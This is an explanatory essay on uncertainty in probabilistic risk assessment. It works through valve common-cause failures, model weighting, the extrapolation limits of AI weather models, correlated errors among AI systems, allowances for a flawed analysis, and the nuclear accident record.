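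The reply depends on how well the flat prior describes real encounters. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, warn that the calculation rests on a questionable hidden assumption, so adding up its results may not give the true long-run number of collisions. Many practitioners still use the calculation. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, accept that it can create a false sense of safety but conclude that operators deciding whether to move a satellite should treat diluted probabilities like any others. They assume that a satellite should stay on course unless there is evidence of danger.

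Balch and colleagues propose instead that operators move a satellite whenever the regions of uncertainty around the two objects overlap. This limits the risk of missing a collision, but with a standard deviation of 500 metres and a 95 per cent region, an operator would have to move the satellite whenever the estimated miss distance was less than about 1.2 kilometres.

Better tracking is often a third option, but the collision probability alone doesn't show when it is worthwhile. In the table, the probability is below 0.01 per cent for standard deviations of both 5 and 500 metres. More tracking is unlikely to change the operator's mind at 5 metres, but at 500 metres it could raise the probability to 1.5 per cent, 300 times higher.

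## Compare the models that could have been used

The figure of 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ accounts for uncertainty about the valves' failure probability, but it still depends on the assumption that the valves fail independently. This assumption is a source of model uncertainty, because a model without it might be just as defensible.

The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) gives the example of MELCOR and MAAP, two computer programs that simulate how a reactor core melts. Both match the available data well, but they make different assumptions about details such as how far solid debris can block a channel. As a result, they can predict different temperatures and amounts of hydrogen, and there is little data to show which is right.

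The two models of a standby valve, which assume either a fixed chance of failure per demand or a steady rate of new faults, can also fit the same records equally well but predict different failure probabilities. This happens if the plant has always tested its valves monthly and now wants to test them every three months. Each valve's failure probability stays at 0.0015 under the fixed-chance model but triples under the steady-rate model, because faults have three times as long to develop. Under the steady-rate model, the chance that two independent valves both fail rises ninefold.

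Analysts can avoid such questions by adopting a consensus model, which has a published basis, has been peer reviewed and is widely used. Drouin and colleagues give the fixed chance of failure per demand as an example. Wide use makes different plants' results easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the model still holds when the test interval changes. As a safeguard, the definition also requires the NRC to have used or accepted the model for the specific kind of application.

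### The shape of the tail

Suppose a valve sticks when friction exceeds what its motor can overcome, and this limit is five standard deviations above the average friction. The failure probability then depends on the shape of the friction distribution. The table compares a normal distribution with a Student t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails. The t distribution has four degrees of freedom and the same mean and variance as the normal.

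| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Student t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.66% | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.24% | 76 |
| 5 | 0.000029% | 0.11% | 3,700 |

The choice of model makes little difference to the estimated probability of the valve sticking at two standard deviations, but at five, the estimate could be about three in ten million demands or one in a thousand, depending on the model.

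As with the valves' opening times, a hundred measurements won't settle the choice between the normal and t distributions. The chance that none of them is more than three standard deviations above the mean is 87 per cent under the normal distribution and 51 per cent under the t distribution. Knowing what causes high friction may help more. If corrosion occasionally makes a valve much stiffer than usual, for example, a normal distribution fitted to clean valves will understate the risk.

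### Common-cause failure

Assumptions about dependence can change the answer just as much. A second valve gives no protection against common-cause failures, which disable both valves at once. For example, valves of the same design may have the same manufacturing defect, a maintenance crew may make the same mistake on both, or the room they share may get too hot.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include them. It assumes that a fraction β of each valve's failures comes from causes that disable both valves, while the rest occur independently. If X is the failure probability of one valve, then:

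P(both fail) = βX + [(1 − β)X]²

With β at 5 per cent, and the means of X and X² from the shared-data calculation, the estimate is:

0.05 × 0.0015 + 0.95² × 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ = 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ + 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 8.0 × 10⁻⁵

The estimate therefore rises about 13-fold, to one failure in 12,500 demands, and common causes account for 93 per cent of it. Even a beta factor of 0.4 per cent would double the earlier estimate.

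The 5 per cent is an assumption, chosen to illustrate the calculation. An engineer should replace it with an estimate for the same kind of valve failing in the same way. Idaho National Laboratory produces such estimates for the NRC. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses data through 2020. *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Zhang, Atwood and Ma, 2023) provides starting distributions for five categories of equipment, including valves.

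These publications use alpha factors, which measure something slightly different from β. For a pair of valves, α₂ is the share of failure events that disable both. Suppose operators always use the valves together and record 950 failures of a single valve and 25 of both. That makes 1,000 valve failures, of which 50 were shared, so β is 5 per cent. But only 25 of the 975 events disabled both valves, so α₂ is 2.6 per cent. The table converts between α₂ and β for valves that operators use together.

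| β | α₂ | Probability that both valves fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 2.6% | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The beta-factor model is crude for larger groups because it assumes that a common cause disables every component. With β at 5 per cent, adding a third identical valve lowers the estimated failure probability only from 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. The alpha-factor model also includes causes that disable two valves out of three, so it can attribute a larger reduction to the third valve.

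### Rerun the analysis or weight the models

Analysts usually handle model uncertainty by choosing one model and rerunning the analysis under credible alternatives. EPRI's worked example for a boiling-water reactor includes reruns for common-cause failure and human error. EPRI also recommends testing logical combinations of changes, because two changes can matter together when neither does alone. For the valves with quarterly tests, adopting either the steady-rate model or a beta factor of 5 per cent alone keeps the estimate below 10⁻⁴, but adopting both raises it above 2 × 10⁻⁴.

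The other treatment gives each model a weight and averages the results. Analysts often set this out as a logic tree, in which each fork is a question about the model and each branch is a possible answer. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. This tree for the valves uses invented weights:

```
Do the valves share     What is the     Weight     Probability that
causes of failure?      beta factor?    of path    both valves fail

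No  (0.2) ------------------------------  0.2        6.0 × 10⁻⁶
Yes (0.8) ---+--------- 1%  (0.25) -----  0.2        2.1 × 10⁻⁵
             +--------- 5%  (0.50) -----  0.4        8.0 × 10⁻⁵
             +--------- 10% (0.25) -----  0.2        1.5 × 10⁻⁴
```

The weighted mean is about 7 × 10⁻⁵. The path with a beta factor of 10 per cent has a fifth of the weight but contributes almost half of the mean.

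Drouin and colleagues describe weighting as unusual in PRA. They name two notable exceptions, the NRC's 1990 study of five plants and a method for earthquake hazards that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee proposed in 1997. In studies like these, experts usually supply the weights.

Weighting the models produces a single mean that a regulator can compare with a limit, and it requires analysts to state how seriously they take each alternative. Rerunning the analysis with a different model shows only that the answer could be 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, not which is more plausible. Analysts can't avoid that judgement by refusing to assign weights, because reporting one model's result in effect gives that model a weight of 1.

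One objection is that a weight is hard to interpret as the probability that a model is correct, because nobody thinks that the beta-factor model is exactly correct, and the tree has no branch for the possibility that every model on it is wrong. Small weights can also decide the result. In the friction example, an analyst who puts 99 per cent on the normal distribution and 1 per cent on the t distribution gets a failure probability about 38 times higher than the normal distribution gives alone. A colleague who puts 5 per cent on the t distribution gets a figure nearly five times higher again, and they may have no data to settle the disagreement.

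Averaging the models' estimates can also hide a question that someone could answer. If the models differ on whether two valves share a power supply, an engineer can check. A weighted mean is a reasonable estimate to use until then, but it shouldn't replace the check.

It therefore seems best to report the result of every branch, along with the weighted mean and the weights, so that readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own. If nobody can defend any particular weights, it is more honest to report only the branch results. Not every alternative is worth this effort, and the ones to examine first are those that could change the decision.

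### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Neural networks have a similar problem, although they have no fault tree that an engineer could redraw. Many networks can fit the same training data about equally well, and training produces one of them. The others might give different answers under distribution shift, when inputs differ from the training data. The most difficult case is extrapolation, where inputs lie outside the range of the training data. For example, an aid that has learned only from valves in cool rooms might have to assess a valve in a hot one.

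Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on global weather data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above and cut the training data by a quarter. As a control, they trained another version on the same number of samples but kept the strong storms.

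They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. For each version, they trained five copies from different random starting points and ran each copy from 51 slightly different initial conditions. None of the forecasts from the version trained without strong storms reached the lowest pressures observed. When they started this version from a storm that was already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The control did about as well as the model trained on all the data, so the smaller training set did not cause these failures.

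For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the fully trained model fell below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. All forecasts from the version trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa, which would suggest a moderate Category 3 storm. The output gave no sign of an error. This version was about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and weaker storms, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

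Whether the model was extrapolating depended on more than a storm's pressure. The training data still contained storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but they didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them. Tropical storms from another ocean were more useful. When the researchers removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, the model could still predict some of the Category 5 storms there, and for 3 of 13 it did about as well as the fully trained version. By analogy, records from another plant's valves are useful if those valves fail for the same reasons, even if the plants look different.

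### Do newer weather models extrapolate better?

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found a similar weakness in models trained on their full data. They tested three leading AI models on local records for heat, cold and wind in 2020. The AI models underestimated how extreme the records were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. A physics-based model did better at nearly all forecast ranges.

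Later studies dispute the explanation. The AI models in that comparison predict the average of the possible outcomes, while the physics-based model simulates one of them. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 °C, a perfect forecast of the average is 40 °C. When we check only the days that reached 42, that forecast is always 2 degrees too low. We should therefore expect even a model that can extrapolate to underestimate records somewhat.

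A fairer test compares models that produce many possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, while 9 to 17 per cent were hotter than every forecast from Google's WeatherNext 2. Records happened about 1.5 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted, but WeatherNext 2 predicted nearly the right number.

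*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI ensembles did better on heat, and that their advantage grew as the margin over the old record increased. But they were still inaccurate for heat at least two standard deviations beyond the local record. Two AI systems predicted about two-thirds as many cases as occurred, and two others predicted more than twice as many. The physics-based ensemble predicted eight times too many. These ratios are rough because only 28 such cases occurred, and many of them may belong to the same heatwaves.

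The two studies checked the forecasts against different reconstructions of past weather, which combine observations with a physical model. When Van Velthoven and colleagues retested the earlier type of forecast, they found that changing the reconstruction alone could reverse the ranking for temperature. Model uncertainty can thus affect the data analysts use to judge their models.

The answer also depends on what the model has to predict. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that an AI ensemble predicted the locations of about 90 per cent of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did, but tended to underestimate their strongest winds.

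None of this refutes the experiment with FourCastNet. The newer systems' training data included strong storms and severe heat from somewhere in the world, and a local record may resemble weather that is common elsewhere. A closer counterexample is StormGen, a model that generates rainfall over southeast Texas. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, from its training. They then gave it the initial rainfall of each withheld storm. For a typical storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

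StormGen can therefore produce storms beyond its training data, but the researchers had instructed it to generate an extreme storm. That is useful for testing flood defences, but it doesn't show how often such storms occur. Similarly, an aid that can describe how both valves might fail may be unable to estimate how often they will.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

AI systems can have common-cause failures too, so if three AI aids all answer "about two in a million", their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each aid has a 10 per cent chance of overlooking a relay that serves both valves. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook it one time in 1,000. If half of each aid's mistakes come from a shared cause, such as a textbook example that treats valves as independent, all three will overlook it about 50 times in 1,000.

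All five FourCastNet copies failed in the same way because they had learned from data without strong storms. Models from different developers can also share data, and Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that the AI weather models they studied tended to make errors on the same events. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for language models, with stronger correlations between more accurate models. Two models with no publicly stated relationship gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

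*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so the errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. For example, if half the events happen and the models' forecasts are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the correlation between the errors is 0.8. We therefore can't tell from the 0.77 how much of their reasoning the models share.

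Software provides a cleaner test, because researchers can compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents instead of human programmers. They collected 48 programs in three programming languages and ran each on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected under independence. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contained them.

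Combining programs still helped. When the researchers let the majority decide in every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. However, one program caused more than half of all individual failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote one bad one. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

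Agreement between methods is more informative when they have different weaknesses. A second aid trained on much the same data might repeat the first one's assumption that the valves are independent. A wiring diagram would show whether the valves share a relay.

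## Allow for missing scenarios and for a mistaken analysis

The estimate of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ allows for causes that disable both valves, but it comes from records of valve failures. It leaves out a rare fire that those records don't contain, and the third valve that a maintenance worker left shut upstream. It also doesn't account for a possible mistake in the analysis. These omissions matter more as the estimate gets smaller, because even an unlikely scenario or mistake can then add more to the probability of failure than everything in the model.

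### Omissions that analysts know about

Drouin and colleagues advise analysts to screen known omissions, which means showing that they are too small to matter. Some, such as a hazard that can't occur close enough to the plant to affect it, need no calculation. For the others, analysts start with pessimistic assumptions and refine them only if the result is too large to ignore. The most pessimistic version, a bounding analysis, combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible frequency. For fires, analysts might assume that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that the sprinklers never work.

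Analysts can usually drop an accident sequence that contributes less than 1 per cent of the core damage frequency for its type of hazard, as long as all the dropped sequences together contribute less than 5 per cent. Without the second condition, they could split one large contribution into many small ones and discard them all.

Suppose the valve room has a fire once in 1,000 years and repairs take a week. If every fire disables both valves, and demands come at random times, fires add 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability per demand. That is about a quarter of the existing estimate, too much to leave out. If the analyst looks more closely and finds that only one fire in 50 could reach both valves, the addition falls to 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.5 per cent of the estimate, which is small enough to leave out. But if a fire in that room also creates a need for the valves, every fire that disables both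 causes a system failure. With monthly use, this adds another 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per demand. Fires now add about 2.6 per cent to the estimate in total, so the analyst should include them in the model.

Screening can also go wrong when analysts consider only the most extreme version of a hazard. A flood that comes once a century may add more risk than the far rarer flood the plant was built to withstand. Screening can also become outdated when conditions change. An analyst may dismiss tornado debris because a barrier protects the equipment, and a maintenance crew may later move the barrier.

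If an omission is too large to screen out, the analyst can add it to the model, or the company can change its plans so that the omission no longer matters. For example, a plant without a fire model could make a proposed change only to equipment that plays no part in surviving a fire. Bounding estimates are a poor substitute for a model when the aim is to rank risks, because they exaggerate some hazards and not others.

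### Omissions nobody has thought of

Unknown omissions can make an estimate too high as well as too low. The NRC's 1990 study of five plants included Surry, which the *Reactor Safety Study* had analysed about 15 years earlier. Between the two studies, engineers discovered that the seals on the reactor's coolant pumps could fail and let water escape. Adding these failures raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold. The estimated core damage frequency still fell, partly because the plant had connected some of its safety systems to those of the reactor next door and engineers had discovered new ways to recover during an accident.

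Engineers can't calculate a bound for an accident that nobody has imagined, so they try to build systems that tolerate surprises. A tank holding an extra hour's supply of water would give operators time to open a valve by hand, whatever had stopped the motors. A third valve from another manufacturer, driven by compressed air, would add a layer of defence that doesn't depend on electric motors. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) recommends similar measures for software built on language models, where developers can't list every possible outcome. It notes that a safety margin protects against errors in the design or the model as well as against unexpected loads.

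Monitoring can help engineers notice an omission before it causes an accident. If a company tests 100 pairs of valves every month, it runs 2,400 single-valve tests a year and should expect 3.6 failures. If it sees 12, the estimated failure probability of 0.0015 per test is almost certainly wrong for these valves, because if it were right, 12 or more failures would occur in fewer than one year in 2,000. The company would probably learn this before any pair of valves failed together. According to Drouin and colleagues, NRC staff look for such monitoring even when the calculated risk is far below the limit.

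### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the analysis behind it is sound. If X is the failure and A means that the analysis is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The analysis gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe X if the analysis A is sound. Suppose a report puts that probability at one in a billion. If the report has a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the report is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million. If the catastrophe did happen, the report was most likely flawed.

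For the valves, suppose that the analysis has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and that the pair would then fail on 1 per cent of demands:

0.99 × 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 0.01 = 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁴

This is one failure in about 5,600 demands, about 80 times the aid's first estimate. More than half of this probability comes from two inputs chosen for illustration, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

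| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Pair fails on 0.1% of demands if flawed | 1% if flawed | 10% if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 10% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻² |

A lower estimate from the analysis would barely change the total. With the inputs in the middle of the table, the total would be about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ whether the analysis gave two in a million or one in a billion.

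The formula adds a branch that the logic tree for the valves lacked, for the possibility that every model on the tree was wrong. Ord and colleagues think the usual division into parameter and model uncertainty misses this possibility because it leaves out plain mistakes and failures of the underlying theory.

### Where the two new inputs come from

Ord and colleagues use the record of published science to estimate the chance that an analysis is flawed. A 2007 study of a database of biomedical papers found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. Using a statistical model, the study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions came from honest errors, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

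Smaller mistakes are more common. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues use such figures to suggest that each simple calculation has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake.

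None of this evidence comes from PRA, and much of it counts errors too small to change a conclusion. It makes a figure between 0.1 and 10 per cent plausible for the chance of a serious flaw, but it doesn't justify 1 per cent in particular. An analyst can do better by considering separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate given the theory, and whether the calculation is correct:

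P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation)

For the valves, the theory might be wrong because a software fault stops them every time a certain signal arrives, so their failures aren't random. The model might omit a relay, and the calculation might confuse a yearly rate with a rate per demand. If the theory, model and calculation each had a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, the analysis would have about a 0.9 per cent chance of being flawed.

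Experts can make such mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

The other input, the failure probability if the analysis is flawed, is usually harder to estimate. For the valves, the engineer could start from the single-valve limit of 0.0015. If that limit were certain, the total would be at most 9.4 × 10⁻⁵. Using 1 per cent instead allows for an error in the 0.0015 itself, so checking where the 0.0015 came from could remove most of the correction.

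Neither input is a measurement, and an engineer might object to using them for that reason. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that this is normal in risk management. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials either. Anyone making the decision can't avoid using rough judgements, and leaving out the correction amounts to judging that it is zero.

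### The collider case

Ord and colleagues tested their argument on fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One fear was that a collider could create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put the probability of such a disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and the analysis relied on the fact that these have not destroyed the stars.

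The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The safety case did contain a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, they got a limit of 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original one. This example supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts can overlook a serious flaw, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

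The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it would create a black hole that consumed the Earth. A 2008 analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano found no significant risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number by itself.

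Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk would have to be to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, its probability must be no more than about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no basis for assuming such a low figure without further argument.

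A physicist could reply that the probability of a new machine destroying the planet is far below 0.15 per cent, even before anyone writes a safety report. The formula can't settle that disagreement, which is about how likely the disaster would seem without the report.

### Does the argument inflate every small risk?

A probability can be very small even if the argument for it might be flawed. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of someone who may have misunderstood how a lottery works. The draw might be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for one ticket holder than for another, so this possibility doesn't change each ticket's chance of winning.

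By the same reasoning, a conceivable disaster is not in itself a reason to avoid an ordinary action. Either dropping a pencil or not dropping it could conceivably destroy the world, and Ord and colleagues see no reason to think one is more likely to do so than the other.

The valves are different because their low estimate depends on the analysis. Without an argument about how the valves' failures are related, the engineer has only the single-valve limit. If that argument fails, the estimate should go back up toward that limit.

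Unless the analysis was deliberately pessimistic, allowing for a flaw in it will tend to raise the mean probability of failure. The true probability could be lower than the estimate, but an estimate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ can be too high by at most 8 × 10⁻⁵, while it can be too low by nearly 1.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to themselves. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take reports at face value, the probability in their example would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, which is 100 times the report's figure.

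The correction isn't always worth making. It might change a 10 per cent risk to 10.001 per cent, which makes no practical difference. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire doesn't justify much study, but the same increase in the chance of a billion deaths does.

### When a second analysis helps

A second analysis can shrink the correction, because both analyses must be flawed before the result loses its support. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The correction for the valves then falls from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, and the total returns to about 8.1 × 10⁻⁵.

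Shared flaws reduce the benefit of using two analyses. If a fifth of each analysis's flaws come from a shared source, such as the same wrong maintenance record, both are flawed about 0.2 per cent of the time. The total is then about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

Giddings and Mangano's case for the Large Hadron Collider combined several arguments with different weaknesses:

1. Several physical theories predict that small black holes would decay almost at once.
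2. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would create such black holes too, and the charge would stop them inside the Earth or other bodies, which have survived.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. Ord and colleagues considered this series of arguments much stronger than a single argument, though they still wanted more checking. They also recommended having one team assess the risk and another try to show that the danger is real, with the teams taking turns criticising each other's work.

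### Limits on how small a claim may be

Nuclear regulators seldom use the formula and have instead adopted rules of thumb about very small numbers. The mildest is the NRC's caution, in its 1990 study, about core damage frequencies below 10⁻⁵ per year. Frequencies that low call for caution because the study may have omitted some accidents, and because uncertainties about the accidents it did include matter relatively more as the total falls. The NRC still published the lower figures, so the caution is a warning to readers rather than a minimum.

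In 2005, the NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* suggested that analysts put the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence no lower than about 10⁻⁵, unless they can justify a lower value. This is because something outside the model, such as an operator's heart attack, could cause all the errors at once. Suppose an accident happens only if operators miss three separate chances to prevent it, and the probability of missing each one is one in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the combined probability is 10⁻⁹. Applying the minimum raises it to about 10⁻⁵, a 10,000-fold increase.

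EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) describes such a value as a placeholder for causes that nobody has thought of. It proposes minimums that depend on the situation. For a simple task, they range from 10⁻⁴ when time is short or operators may be distracted to 10⁻⁶ when the task is familiar and there is ample time. MERMOS, another method of human reliability analysis, adds a residual probability of between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ to every result instead of replacing low results with a minimum. This residual probability works much like the second term of Ord and colleagues' formula.

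Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) that a company relying on redundant parts should generally not claim that common causes disable them less than once in 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods can support for a simple system. For complex or novel systems, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. ONR would consider a figure below one in 100,000 in exceptional cases with strong evidence. Otherwise, a company that needs better reliability should provide at least two independent safety measures.

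Computer-based systems are treated with particular caution, as the earlier draft limit of 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software showed. An ONR guide explains that they are inherently complex and that traditional methods of assessing reliability don't suit them.

The aid's first answer of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ would be too low for ONR to accept even if the valves were a simple system. The common-cause estimate of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ would be acceptable for a simple system, but not for a software-controlled one, where the limit is 10⁻⁴. These limits could change, since ONR has put a new edition of its principles out for consultation.

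### The case against fixed floors

The basis for the exact numbers is weak. EPRI acknowledges that the minimums for human error reflect the judgement of the people who proposed them, without objective evidence. In its survey of six American utilities, some used no minimum for combinations of errors, while others used values from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵.

*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) explains how setting a minimum probability can count the same cause twice. Suppose two accident sequences start with the same event and each involves several human errors. Raising the probability of each combination of errors to 10⁻⁵ gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. But if the unmodelled cause is one operator's heart attack, which would lead to both sequences, the total should be 10⁻⁵. A plant model may contain thousands of sequences, so the excess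 can be large.

Minimums can also hide useful differences. A sequence with five chances to recover may get the same probability as one with two, although the plant is much better protected against the first. Because the minimum stands for unknown causes, managers can't use it to decide what to improve. EPRI adds that the NRC's minimum of 10⁻⁵ has moved some inspection findings out of the lowest risk category, even though the analysis would otherwise have rated their risk as very low.

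Supporters have good reasons for wanting some limit. PRA software discards very small contributions, so if analysts wrongly assume that errors are independent, the software can drop an important sequence before any reviewer sees it. Analysts also vary in how carefully they look for links between errors. Presley and colleagues accept these concerns. They think the NRC may have meant its figure as a prompt to look again at low results, but that many analysts have treated it as an absolute limit.

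Using the limit as a prompt seems better. When an estimate falls below 10⁻⁵, a reviewer should ask what could link the failures, and the answer should go into the model. Any further allowance for unknown causes should go in the final result, where readers can see it. Analysts should also apply Ord and colleagues' formula to the final result rather than to each sequence, because adding 10⁻⁴ to each of 1,000 sequences would by itself add 0.1 to the total.

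### The record of core-damage accidents

We can roughly check probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) against the operating record of nuclear reactors. Commercial reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years. Accidents melted or destroyed cores at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down. Part of the fuel also melted at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and in two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. The observed accident rate depends on which of these events are counted.

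| What counts | Number | Approximate reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors in those accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Reactors, including partial melts | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Major accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Major accidents in the United States since 1979 | 0 | 4,500 | Below 1 in 1,500 (95% bound) |

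The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the world's reactors would be expected to have had one accident so far, and the chance of three or more would be about 8 per cent. There have been three, involving five reactors. Counting each reactor as an independent event would lower the chance to about 0.4 per cent, but the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. The record therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors.

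The evidence against much lower figures is stronger. If the average rate were one in 100,000, three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would have a probability of about 0.1 per cent. If the rate were one in a million, the probability would be about one in 750,000.

Defenders of PRA can fairly object that the study analysed two American plants and that Chernobyl had a very different design. They can also point out that operators have improved their plants after each accident, so old accidents overstate the present risk. But excluding every accident whose cause engineers have since fixed would make any safety record look good, and the next accident may have a cause that nobody has noticed yet.

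An analysis limited to failures inside the plant would have missed the tsunami at Fukushima, however good its data on pumps and valves. The accident record includes such causes whether or not anyone thought of them. But it can't give the risk at a particular plant, because it averages over good and bad designs, sites and operators.

### What an AI aid adds

Besides inventing inputs, an aid may write code that runs but answers a slightly different question, or omit a hazard without saying so. People make these mistakes too. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88 per cent of spreadsheets, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units. But an aid can produce an analysis that looks complete in minutes, before anybody has questioned its assumptions.

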